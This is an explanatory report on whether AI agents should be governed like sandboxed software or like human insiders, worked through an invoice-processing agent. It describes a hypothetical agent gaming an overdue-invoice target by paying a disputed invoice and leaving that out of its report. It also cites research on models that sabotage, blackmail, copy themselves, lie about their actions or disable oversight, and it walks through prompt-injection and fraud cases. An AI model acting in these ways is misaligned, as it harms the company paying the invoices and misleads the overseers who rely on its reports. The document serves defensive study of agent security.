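# Should AI Agents Be Governed Like Software Processes or Like Human Insiders?

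## What AI agents, process isolation and insider-threat programs are

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as a shell, a browser, e-mail or a payment system. Companies and government departments now give agents credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on another system) and leave them to finish tasks alone. Two older fields offer methods for keeping agents from doing damage. Both have decades of practice, computer security in confining untrusted programs and personnel security in watching people who could not do their jobs unless their organization trusted them.

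A company might use an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The invoice agent reads a mailbox that anyone can email. It opens each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, checks quantities and prices against the delivery record, and prepares a payment, which a manager releases with the rest of the day's batch. The agent has the same access as the clerk who used to do this work. Its mailbox token lets it read and send mail. Its login to the accounting system lets it correct supplier records, including bank details, since suppliers sometimes change banks. Its key to the bank's payment interface lets it draft payments but not release them.

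*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Nobody wrote out the agent's steps in advance. The loop starts when the runtime, the ordinary program around the model, combines standing instructions, tool descriptions, stored notes and the newly arrived e-mail into one long text. The model takes in this text and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a search for an order number. The runtime carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model signals that it is done or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

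Older invoice software also calls tools, and some of it calls a language model, but it follows a path that a programmer fixed in advance. *AI Agents* (Dern, 2025), an article for the identity-security vendor Oasis Security, takes the usual terms for this difference from the AI developer Anthropic. In a workflow, the model and its tools follow predefined code, while in an agent, the model directs the process and decides as it goes how to reach the result.

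That freedom lets the agent do more than the company asked. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the task a user authorizes and the resources an operating system grants. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a project's results and summarize them has approved only that, yet the agent's process often receives general powers to read files, use the network and start other programs. The company's clerk could also have done more than asked, such as drafting a payment to a cousin. The company made that risk tolerable by choosing the clerk carefully, having a manager review the work, and relying on the clerk's wish to keep the job. The invoice agent has the clerk's access without those safeguards.

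### Processes and isolation

A process is a running program, together with the memory, open files and permissions that the operating system has assigned to it. Each process can access only its own memory. To use anything else, such as a file, a network connection or another program, it must send a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which can deny it. Process isolation means that the operating system, or a hypervisor (a layer that runs several operating systems side by side on one machine), limits what the program can access, and the program cannot change those limits. A sandbox is an environment isolated in this way. Engineers usually set its limits by the principle of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access that the current task needs.

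None of this depends on the program's purpose or its author's intentions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that operating-system designers assume any running program may be hostile, whereas agent makers have treated the model as a cooperative component. The paper finds that, by default, the model's output runs with the full authority of the user whose machine it is on. Sandboxes and approval prompts limit that authority at the agent's outer boundary, but the agent has no lower privilege level inside for material it should not trust.

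A company could put the invoice agent in a sandbox from which it can reach only the mail server, the accounting system and the bank. The agent then couldn't reach the payroll files, whatever text arrived by e-mail, but it could still draft a wrong payment to a real supplier, because drafting payments is its job. Security people call this authorized misuse, meaning harm that a person or program does using only access the organization granted. Much of the disagreement about agents is over how much of the danger comes from authorized misuse.

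### Insiders and insider-threat programs

People who study insiders focus on the misuse of authorized access. The American federal definitions are the most widely copied, and they cover more than spies and thieves. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains the presidential order that set up the federal programs and the policy that followed a year later. The policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and insider threat as the risk that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security.

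For organizations outside government, *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offers a broad definition. It includes people who once had access and people who only know how the organization works, and it covers "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". An employee who opens an infected attachment fits the definition, and so does one who mistypes an address and sends a confidential document to a competitor. The CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have collected insider cases since 2001. Their *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines the threat as the potential for someone with present or past access to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organization.

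An insider need not be malicious, so one can call an AI agent an insider without first settling whether a machine can mean harm. The obstacle in the official texts is the word "person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note that most of the American frameworks refer to persons or personnel, and conclude that agents on government networks fall into a gap in coverage. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

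Official usage has not followed them. When CISA revised its guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026, the new material on AI dealt with people who use AI to manipulate or deceive employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some practitioners want a broader definition. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, counts among insiders "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". This report uses "insider" in that wider sense, to mean someone or something with authorized access that can use it, knowingly or not, to do harm.

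An insider-threat program is an organization's response to the risk posed by its own insiders. Federal programs aim to deter employees from becoming threats, detect those who pose a risk, and limit the damage. A central team combines what the security, personnel and computer departments know about a person with records of that person's network activity, and opens an inquiry if the combined information is worrying. It also trains colleagues to report concerns. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sorts the 26 minimum standards for such programs into six categories, most of which concern people and information. Insider programs also limit access. Least privilege is among the 22 practices that Gardner and colleagues recommend, one place below the behavioral baseline, a statistical picture of normal activity against which unusual activity stands out. Insider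 programs differ from isolation mainly in adding measures, such as monitoring, that apply once someone has access.

### Three ways an agent can do harm

Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment of €40,000 to the wrong bank account and the manager releases it. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

The agent may have made a mistake, such as matching the invoice to the wrong supplier because two have similar names, or misreading a digit in a scanned document. It was pursuing the intended goal throughout but made an error in carrying it out. This is the counterpart of CISA's example of a mistyped e-mail address.

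An outsider can also hijack an agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow the outsider's instructions. For example, an attacker sends an ordinary-looking invoice with a line in pale grey type at the foot of the page, telling whatever system processes the document to update a certain supplier's account number before paying. The runtime extracts the attachment's text and adds it to the model's other input. If the model follows the planted line, the runtime executes the resulting request with the agent's own credentials. Li and colleagues compare this to a classic attack on software in which hostile input takes control of what a program does next. They say it happens because the company's standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all arrive in the same model, which cannot tell them apart. Pirch and colleagues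 examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into a single shared context.

Ordinary filters have little to detect when an attacker puts an instruction inside a tool's reply. The injected instruction is well-formed data, as *AgentKernel* (2026) observes, and it breaks no rule about which system calls a process may make. Forged letters about new bank details have likewise tricked clerks into making payments, but a clerk knows that the letter came from outside and that the company's rules came from the company. A model receives its rules and outside content as parts of the same text, and developers are still trying to find a way to separate the two reliably.

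The remaining possibility is that the agent pursued a goal nobody intended. Pistillo and colleagues use "misalignment" for a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. A misaligned action is one that serves such a goal. Suppose the company told the invoice agent to keep the number of overdue invoices low. The agent finds that a disputed invoice disappears from the overdue list once a payment is made, and that the payment goes through most smoothly to an old account whose details raise no queries. The agent hasn't misread anything or received a message from an outsider. It would be worse if the agent also left the dispute out of its note to the manager.

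Much less is known about how often this happens outside the laboratory than about how often mistakes or injection do. Pistillo and colleagues list behaviors such as sabotage, blackmail and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. The examples come mostly from research settings, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so at work. Martin and Mercer are more sceptical about the vocabulary, and suggest that what looks like calculated deceit may be only a by-product of statistical prediction applied to ambiguous instructions. Even so, two of the characteristics they use to classify human insiders also distinguish the stories about the €40,000. Intentionality is how deliberate the harmful act is, and external influence is how far somebody else directs it. A mistake involves neither, a hijacked agent acts under external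 influence, and a misaligned agent acts without that influence but in a way that at least resembles intention.

All three cases appear in the accounts as the same entry, one payment made with valid credentials to an account on file. Booth similarly says that when a person or machine uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from error or from a compromised account. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second check on the arithmetic helps a good deal against mistakes but does little to stop an attacker who can send messages to the mailbox every day until one works.

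### Three positions and where they part

People who would govern agents as software processes think an organization should treat the AI model as untrusted and enforce every important limit through components the model cannot alter. Those who would govern agents as insiders think an agent with a trusted employee's access should, like the employee, be tested before it receives access, monitored while it has access, and subject to a procedure for revoking it. A third group thinks neither approach is sufficient and would combine them or write separate rules. Dern, for example, argues that agents are not employees and that companies cannot manage them as if they were.

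These positions partly overlap. Pirch and colleagues, who want to borrow from operating systems, concede that some of what agents do remains insecure by design. Pistillo and colleagues, who want to borrow from insider-threat programs, also ask for controls that hold when testing and monitoring fail. They still disagree on a few questions, and evidence could change the answers.

One question is whether an agent's goals matter. A sandbox imposes the same limits on a faulty program as on a scheming one. But a faulty program runs into those limits at random, while an agent pursuing a goal may look for another route when the first one fails, so small gaps in the sandbox matter more. Dern writes that agents have no intent and only execute tasks according to logic and objectives. Pistillo and colleagues regard the pursuit of unintended goals as a central part of the risk, and call agents "functionally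 indistinguishable" from human insiders in the danger they pose.

Another question is whether anyone can restrict an agent's access tightly enough. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions which look harmless individually can combine into a risk that no permission-by-permission review would find. The invoice agent, for example, needs to read mail from strangers, correct supplier records and draft payments. Together, these permissions could let a stranger's e-mail lead to a payment, with one tired manager as the last check. The company could prevent this by having a person handle bank details, but the agent would be less useful. The case for governing agents like software is strongest where such restrictions make the agent only slightly less useful. Martin and Mercer doubt that restrictions are ever enough, because they think access controls always have gaps and a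 determined insider usually finds a way around them. They base this on experience with people and give no figures.

Monitoring an agent works only if someone can recognize when its behavior is abnormal, which is hard even with people. Mika Aalto of the security-training company Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being monitored are authorized users doing their work. Martin and Mercer add that practitioners still lack reliable early signs of trouble in people and know less about what to look for in a language model. However, a model can be put through any number of automated tests, since it doesn't tire.

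Other measures work through a person's prospects and reputation. Martin and Mercer find that the usual checks on a job applicant, such as identity papers, criminal records and work history, do not carry over directly to an AI system, although evaluations of its honesty and competence might take their place. They redirect deterrence toward outsiders who might try to manipulate an agent. Dern notes that an agent often has no designated owner who answers for it and no formal process for revoking its access when the job ends. The company can switch off the invoice agent in a second, but it is far from clear that the prospect of shutdown affects the agent's conduct beforehand, or that any effect would be welcome.

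## The case for governing agents as software processes

The main argument for governing agents as software processes is that a limit enforced by an outside component holds whatever the agent is trying to do, so nobody has to predict or identify its motives. For example, if the company's accounting system rejects every request from the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details, it blocks the change whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. Even people who think well of language models can accept this argument, because nobody can yet show that a particular model will behave well on every input.

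The argument is some fifty years old, and the people who first made it were worried about human users.

### From vetted users to enforced limits

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its usual safeguard was to clear every user for the most secret material on the machine, which in theory removed any threat from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel on the problem. The panel thought better technical protection might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent, partly because fewer people would need clearances.

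The panel assumed a "malicious user" who already has legitimate access and can write and run programs on the machine, which makes that person an insider by any of the modern definitions. It proposed a defense called the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that no program be able to tamper with the monitor, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the last requirement.

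A line in the invoice agent's standing instructions, such as "never pay an account that is not on file", fails all three requirements. Text in an e-mail can change its effect, nothing guarantees that the model applies it to every payment, and nobody can analyze a large language model completely. Anderson also did not accept testing as proof of safety. Teams of hired attackers had broken every system they tried, but the panel wrote that if a team ever failed, the system's security would still be unknown. The same reasoning applies to a model that has passed behavioral tests.

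A year later, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would work, but Lampson thought it impractical. He listed leaks that designers tend to overlook. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, since its owner gets a copy, or it could vary its load on the machine so that another program could read a message from the slowdowns. He used the term "covert channels" for paths like the slowdowns, which nobody intended for communication. For the bill, he proposed letting the customer determine what goes into it, as a buyer does with a purchase order. The invoice agent's outgoing mail can leak data in a similar way, because a polite reply to one supplier can contain another supplier's prices.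 Under Lampson's remedy, the company would write the replies itself and let the agent choose among them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) turned this kind of experience into design principles, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for computer security students. One is least privilege, which limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after misuse. Another is to deny access unless a rule grants it. If a designer forgets such a rule, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition in a system that allows access by default can go unnoticed for years. The list also includes separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different parties for an important action, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough.

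These rules all depend on whether a program has the authority to do something. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case in which the program had the authority and the result was still wrong. Customers of Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, shared a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. A customer asked the compiler to save some optional output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. Because the request to write came from the compiler, which had permission, the operating system let the output overwrite the billing records.

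Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two parties and had no way to indicate whose it was using for a given write. Tymshare tried adding rules, and the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a thing and grant the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not help.

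The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company gave it a bank key, and whoever sent the e-mail gave it an account number. The agent combines the two into a single request before the bank's interface receives it.

### The layers of a sandbox

Engineers build a sandbox from several mechanisms, since each one leaves gaps. The simplest is to give the agent its own user account, so that the operating system's ordinary permissions keep it out of other people's private files. File rules are more precise. For example, Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a program without administrator rights confine itself and every program it starts to named folders.

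Linux has several hundred system calls, which are the requests a process can make to the kernel. A system-call filter rejects the ones a program doesn't need. For example, software that extracts text from invoices never needs to load a device driver. Blocking that call also protects the kernel code behind it from attack.

Namespaces change what a process can see. A process in a namespace may have its own file tree, list of running programs and network connections, with no names for anything outside. A container combines namespaces with filters, resource limits and a packaged set of files. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the virtual machine from the host. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still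 defeat the hypervisor to reach the host.

None of this stops the agent from sending data to a server it can reach. To limit where data can go, engineers route all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each connection against a list of permitted destinations. They can also move the agent's credentials into a broker outside the sandbox. The agent sends the broker a request without a password, and the broker checks the request, adds the password and forwards it. A hijacked agent then has no password to leak. It can still send requests through the broker, so the broker needs rules about what it will forward, or it becomes another confused deputy.

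Red Hat (2026), in *Layered Sandboxing for AI Agents*, tested how far two of these layers overlap. It ran one copy of a coding agent in a virtual machine, one behind an outbound proxy with file rules on a shared kernel, and one with both protections. On each copy, it tried a command that posts secrets to an outside server and an exploit for a kernel flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The virtual machine alone didn't stop the secrets from leaking, and the proxy and file rules alone didn't contain the exploit, but the copy with both protections stopped both attacks. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and chose attacks that suited its argument, but the result follows from the designs, because a hypervisor doesn't inspect web requests and a proxy that relies on the host's kernel fails if that kernel is compromised.

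### Sandlock

Virtual machines and containers take time to start, and a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a lighter sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights. If a rule doesn't depend on what happens during the run, such as "read only this folder", Sandlock gives it to the kernel before the confined program starts. When a rule does depend on what happens during the run, such as a limit on where the program can connect, the kernel pauses the program's call and passes it to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox.

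A hostile program could try to have one address checked and then swap in another before the connection opens. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock denies any operation it cannot check safely. The software that runs the agent can also tighten the rules partway through, for example by cutting off the network after a package is installed and before its untested code runs.

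On Wang and Zheng's test machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, the most common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. A database ran at its normal speed inside Sandlock, within measurement error. A network round trip through the supervisor took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible delay next to a call to a language model. With delays this small, speed is not a good reason to run agents without a sandbox. The evidence on security is weaker. Sandlock followed the policy in all ten checks, but the checks used ordinary requests, and nobody in the study tried hard to break out.

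Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, few enough for the kind of review Anderson wanted. But it depends on the Linux kernel, which is vastly larger than the operating system he rejected. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a virtual machine when hostile parties share a computer.

They also concede that confining a single process cannot stop prompt injection, because a legitimate step often needs private data, outside content and a way to communicate, all at once. Sandlock can split a task into stages with different permissions, so the stage that reads a stranger's document has no network access. This limits what each stage can do, but a hijacked stage can still pass on false data.

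### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Other designers split the model's work similarly. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed using two language models, one that chooses actions and never receives outside content, and one that processes outside content and has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a working version of the idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its mechanism, which would work as follows for an invoice.

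The deciding model receives the company's request and a description of the tools, then writes a short program: fetch the message, extract the order number and amount, look up the order, check it against the invoice, and draft the payment. For the extraction step, the program passes the invoice to the reading model, which returns an order number and an amount. An interpreter, the component that runs the program, records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without the right to read it. Because the program is written before the e-mail is opened, a line of pale grey text can corrupt the amount but cannot add a step.

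This differs from trying to recognize an attack, and tests show the difference. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an automated attacker that revised its planted text over six rounds, knowing only which attempts had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for text resembling instructions, blocked every stock attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, but failed 28 percent of the time against the revised attacks. Rewording an attack gains little against CaMeL, which does not need to recognize attacks, and it was the most effective of the ten defenses overall.

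CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the reduction on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, with no attacks present. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Tasks are harder under CaMeL partly because the deciding model must write its program before it has seen any data, whereas an ordinary agent can read an oddly formatted reply and adapt. To get reasonable results from CaMeL, the researchers had to document the exact format of each tool's output in advance.

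CaMeL's benefit also depends on the model. In a separate test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average but never against GPT-5.5, so the test could detect no security gain from adding CaMeL to that model. The researchers warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attackers in large trials have succeeded against every leading model tried. A company that relies on the model's own resistance is betting that no attacker will find wording that works, and a payment system gives attackers a good reason to keep looking.

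CaMeL's guarantee also does not extend to requests passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One record in the database contained a planted instruction. The first agent fetched the records safely and the second summarized them safely, but the second then put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, no attack in their test succeeded, but task success fell by another 3.2 points on average. They ran all these experiments without any policies on the data passed to tools, so the results cover which steps an agent takes but not whether the data it uses in them is right, such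 as the amount of a payment.

Systems of this kind use information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where it can go. Later work has examined why this makes agents less useful and how to reduce the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the number of tool calls a task needs, so long tasks tend to suffer more. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to an agent's command line, notes that blocking a forbidden step can stop harmless work if nobody can approve an exception.

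*APPA* (2026) gives the agent a way to recover after a block. Under one of its test settings, APPA completed 69 to 77 percent of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36 to 45 percent for a simpler setup based on FIDES, an earlier labeling system. With enforcement switched off, agents completed at least 90 percent of tasks, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 40 percent of runs. Protection also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use a web browser, cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as an unprotected agent. For a company checking a €40,000 invoice, that expense is small and matters less than the lost tasks.

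Invoice processing suits CaMeL unusually well because the steps hardly change from one invoice to the next. This is also a problem for the software school, because a program whose steps are fixed before it reads anything is close to the older invoice software that agents were supposed to improve on. The deciding model does still write a new program for each request. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a screen, with all the branches of the plan written before any model looks at the screen. But an agent can have less of this protection the more it needs to change course because of what it reads.

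### A policy for the invoice agent

With these parts, the company can write an isolation policy without changing the agent's job. The policy forbids every action that no rule permits.

| Rule | What it stops |
|---|---|
| 1. Run under an account of its own, with no administrator rights. | Reading or changing employees' files |
| 2. Read only the program's own files and the current invoice. Write only to a scratch folder, which the host deletes after each invoice. | Collecting other suppliers' invoices, or leaving planted text for a later run |
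| 3. Start no program except the text extractor. Block system calls that it doesn't need. | Running malware that arrives as an attachment |
| 4. Run in a virtual machine with its own kernel. | Reaching the company's other systems through a flaw in a shared kernel |
| 5. Connect only to the broker, which forwards requests to the mail server, the accounting system, the bank and the model's provider. | Sending data to an attacker's server, or downloading tools |
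| 6. Keep the mailbox token, accounting login and bank key in the broker. | Stealing credentials |
| 7. Read the invoice mailbox. Send mail only to addresses in the supplier records. | Mailing price lists to a stranger |
| 8. In the accounting system, read orders and deliveries, and read and edit supplier records. | Reading payroll, or altering the ledger |
| 9. At the bank, create draft payments. Never release them. | Paying anyone without the manager |

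An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to send the supplier list to a web address. If the model follows it, rule 5 blocks the connection. If the instruction is to e-mail the list, rule 7 blocks the message unless the attacker controls an address already on file. An attacker who uses an attachment to exploit the text extractor gains control of a program inside a virtual machine that has no credentials, can read only one document and can connect to only one place. These protections don't depend on the model noticing the attack.

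Following the earlier example's hidden instruction to change a supplier's account number breaks none of the nine rules, because rule 8 allows the edit. CaMeL would help here because a hidden instruction cannot add an edit to a program that contains none, but the attacker has a simpler option.

### A fraudulent invoice through the permitted channel

A criminal takes over a real supplier's e-mail account and sends an invoice for a real order. The quantities and prices match the delivery record. Only the account number is false, and it is printed under a note that the supplier has changed banks. The invoice contains no hidden text or instructions to the agent. The agent updates the supplier's record and drafts a payment of €40,000. The manager sees a familiar supplier and an expected amount, and releases the payment.

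Splitting the models doesn't solve this by itself. The company wants the agent to record changes of bank, so the deciding model's program has a branch for that case, and the false note makes the program take it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the company's request allowed both branches. Ma and colleagues give a similar example, "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", where the file supplies both the payee and the amount. A policy on data could reject any account number that comes from an e-mail, but *SPA* (2026) observes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on such policies, written tool by tool, being correct and complete.

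Lampson anticipated this general problem, writing that even a program with no unauthorized access can harm its customer because "it may not perform as advertised". He knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer at least keeps the incorrect output as evidence for a claim, just as the company would have a complete record of its payment to the criminal.

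Defenders of the software approach reply that the policy was too permissive. The agent never needed the right to change bank details, only a way to report that a supplier had asked for a change. So the company removes that right from rule 8, and an employee confirms each change by calling the supplier on the number already on file. To request a payment from the bank, the agent now submits an order number and an amount instead of an account number, and the broker looks up the supplier and its account. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the agent can no longer name a payee that an order hasn't already authorized.

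The broker can also check amounts, rejecting any draft that exceeds the unpaid value of the goods received or is for an invoice marked as disputed. A limit on each payment is weak because an attacker can split €40,000 into ten payments of €4,000, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. Suppose one manager can release at most €20,000 a day, and the company compares its payments with suppliers' own statements every five working days. Then at most €100,000 can be misdirected on one person's approval before someone has a chance to notice. The company can calculate that figure without any theory of how the agent thinks, and can reduce it by lowering the daily limit or checking statements more often.

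The bank requires a second person's approval above the daily limit. This two-key principle should be enforced in the bank's software, where neither the agent nor the broker holds an approver's credentials. Instructing the agent to seek a second opinion would not be a substitute.

These additions block most of the ways the €40,000 could have gone to the wrong account. The criminal's new account number never reaches the bank. An agent trying to clear a disputed invoice from the overdue list cannot pay it, and it cannot choose an old account. A payment directed to the wrong supplier because of a similar name fails unless that supplier is owed at least that much for delivered goods. The reply is strong for work like this, where orders, deliveries and balances are already recorded.

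This approach still has drawbacks. Each rule moves a decision from the agent to code or to a person. Suppliers do change banks, send partial deliveries and bill for things nobody ordered in advance, and every exception the company allows for such cases makes the rules harder to get right, as Tymshare found. Somebody also has to keep checking that the rules still fit the business. The rules depend on accurate records, so an employee who enters a false order and confirms a false delivery will still get paid. The bank's software will also accept two approvals even if neither approver read what they were approving.

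The method is harder to apply where no record shows whether the agent did the job properly. An agent that answers customer complaints can do damage by making a promise the company never intended. Code can control whom the agent writes to and how many messages it sends, but it could reliably prevent bad promises only by restricting the agent to prepared replies.

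## The case for governing agents as human insiders

People who would govern agents as insiders start from cases like an agent that answers customer complaints, which is useful because it can decide what to offer. Restricting it to prepared replies would defeat its purpose. The more useful an agent is, the more of the harm it could do falls within its permissions, and insider-threat programs exist to address that kind of harm. A clerk who can approve refunds can approve them for friends. Software can cap the refunds but can't distinguish a friend from a deserving customer, so employers choose clerks carefully, review their refunds and keep a way to remove a clerk quickly.

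In *AI agents are the new insider threat*, an article for the identity-security vendor Okta, Rasmussen (2026) reports that Mrityunjay Gautam, security chief of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, thinks companies cannot secure agents as they secure other software. Gautam says the usual inventory of a program's components leaves out what matters about an agent, that it connects to the company's data and acts on someone's behalf. He also says that asking users for permission, a common safeguard, becomes less effective with repetition. Users get into the habit of saying yes without reading, and eventually they tell the agent to stop asking.

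Many security chiefs now think this way. The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 of them and found insider risk from AI agents at 95 percent of companies (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). A vendor's survey is better evidence of what security chiefs worry about than of how much damage agents do.

### Martin and Mercer's comparison

Martin and Mercer, a personnel-security specialist and an AI researcher, give the most detailed comparison of human and AI insiders. Their definition depends on trust, which they describe as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or good behavior. An organization trusts someone or something by giving it access to things the organization values. An insider betrays that trust by using the access, or intending to use it, in ways that could cause harm.

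They judge a person's trustworthiness by benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over to AI reasonably well, but that benign intentions are "less clear-cut". This is a serious gap because a well-meaning clerk will probably act sensibly in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas a record of competence and consistency is mostly evidence about situations like those already seen.

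The case histories of human insiders differ on five main variables: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing and access. The first two distinguish the mistaken, hijacked and misaligned versions of the invoice agent.

Covertness is how far an insider conceals its actions. Organizations tend to underestimate hidden insiders because they assume that no evidence of insiders means there are none. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be even harder to find, since they work faster than people and may have learned from every published insider case. But a company can record every tool request an agent makes and every line of text it produces, while it has no comparable record of a clerk's work. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it is not a literal account of how the model reached its answer, though Martin and Mercer point out that people's explanations of their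 own decisions have the same defect.

Timing concerns whether the insider became inclined to do harm before or after joining. Most known human insiders turned after joining, while deliberate infiltration is less common. A deployed AI system might change because it encounters new data or because an attacker interferes with it. It might also change because well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". For example, one manager might tell an invoice agent to pay small suppliers promptly, and another might tell it to stop raising minor queries. After ten such edits, the agent might pay invoices before raising any queries about them.

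An insider's access determines how much harm they can do without gaining more access. Agents often start with more access than people do because organizations deploy them to handle more information than any clerk could. They might also persuade people to grant them further access, for example by telling a manager that a task is impossible without another permission.

Martin and Mercer suggest adding vulnerability, physicality and accountability to the comparison between people and models. Both are open to manipulation, though by different mechanisms, and models can do less physical harm, at least for now. The comparison fails most plainly on accountability. Courts can punish a person, but it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, and there is no agreement on who should answer in its place.

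Their model divides measures against insiders into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before an organization grants access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring, come afterwards. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both.

In-trust measures carry over to agents most easily. Software that flags unusual activity or blocks data leaks can monitor an agent's account just as it monitors a clerk's. Human colleagues also notice when someone is acting strangely. To fill this role for agents, Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. This substitute is weaker in at least one way, because planted text that fools one model may also fool its checker. Foundations mostly concern the people around the agent. A clerk who expects blame for delaying the payment run will not report an odd draft, whether a person or an agent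 prepared it.

Martin and Mercer call their own field, personnel security, immature compared with cyber security, and say many of its practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". A company that applies these practices to agents is using methods that nobody has fully tested on people.

### The Apollo Research memorandum

Pistillo and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the American policy group AI Policy Network, apply the comparison to government. They reduce insider risk to authorized access and actions that can damage national security.

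The US Department of War already runs AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build there may handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Besides misaligned actions seen in research settings, the memorandum lists behaviors that would make other harm worse, such as covertly gaining access to a restricted tool, lying about what the model has done, and trying to disable oversight. The human parallel is Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state and hid it for decades.

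Pistillo and colleagues conclude from these two elements that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by personnel. They add that the gap in rules written for "a person" could make an AI model a greater risk than an employee, whom an insider-risk program at least monitors.

They recommend that agencies test a model adversarially under the conditions of the job it will do, monitor it continuously, and promptly report and block misaligned actions. Agencies should also have controls that prevent harm if a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring. They would decide in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and how to contain it, revoke its authority and hold a formal review. The human precedents are Trusted Workforce 2.0, the federal scheme for continuously vetting cleared staff, and the common guidelines for judging who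 may see classified information.

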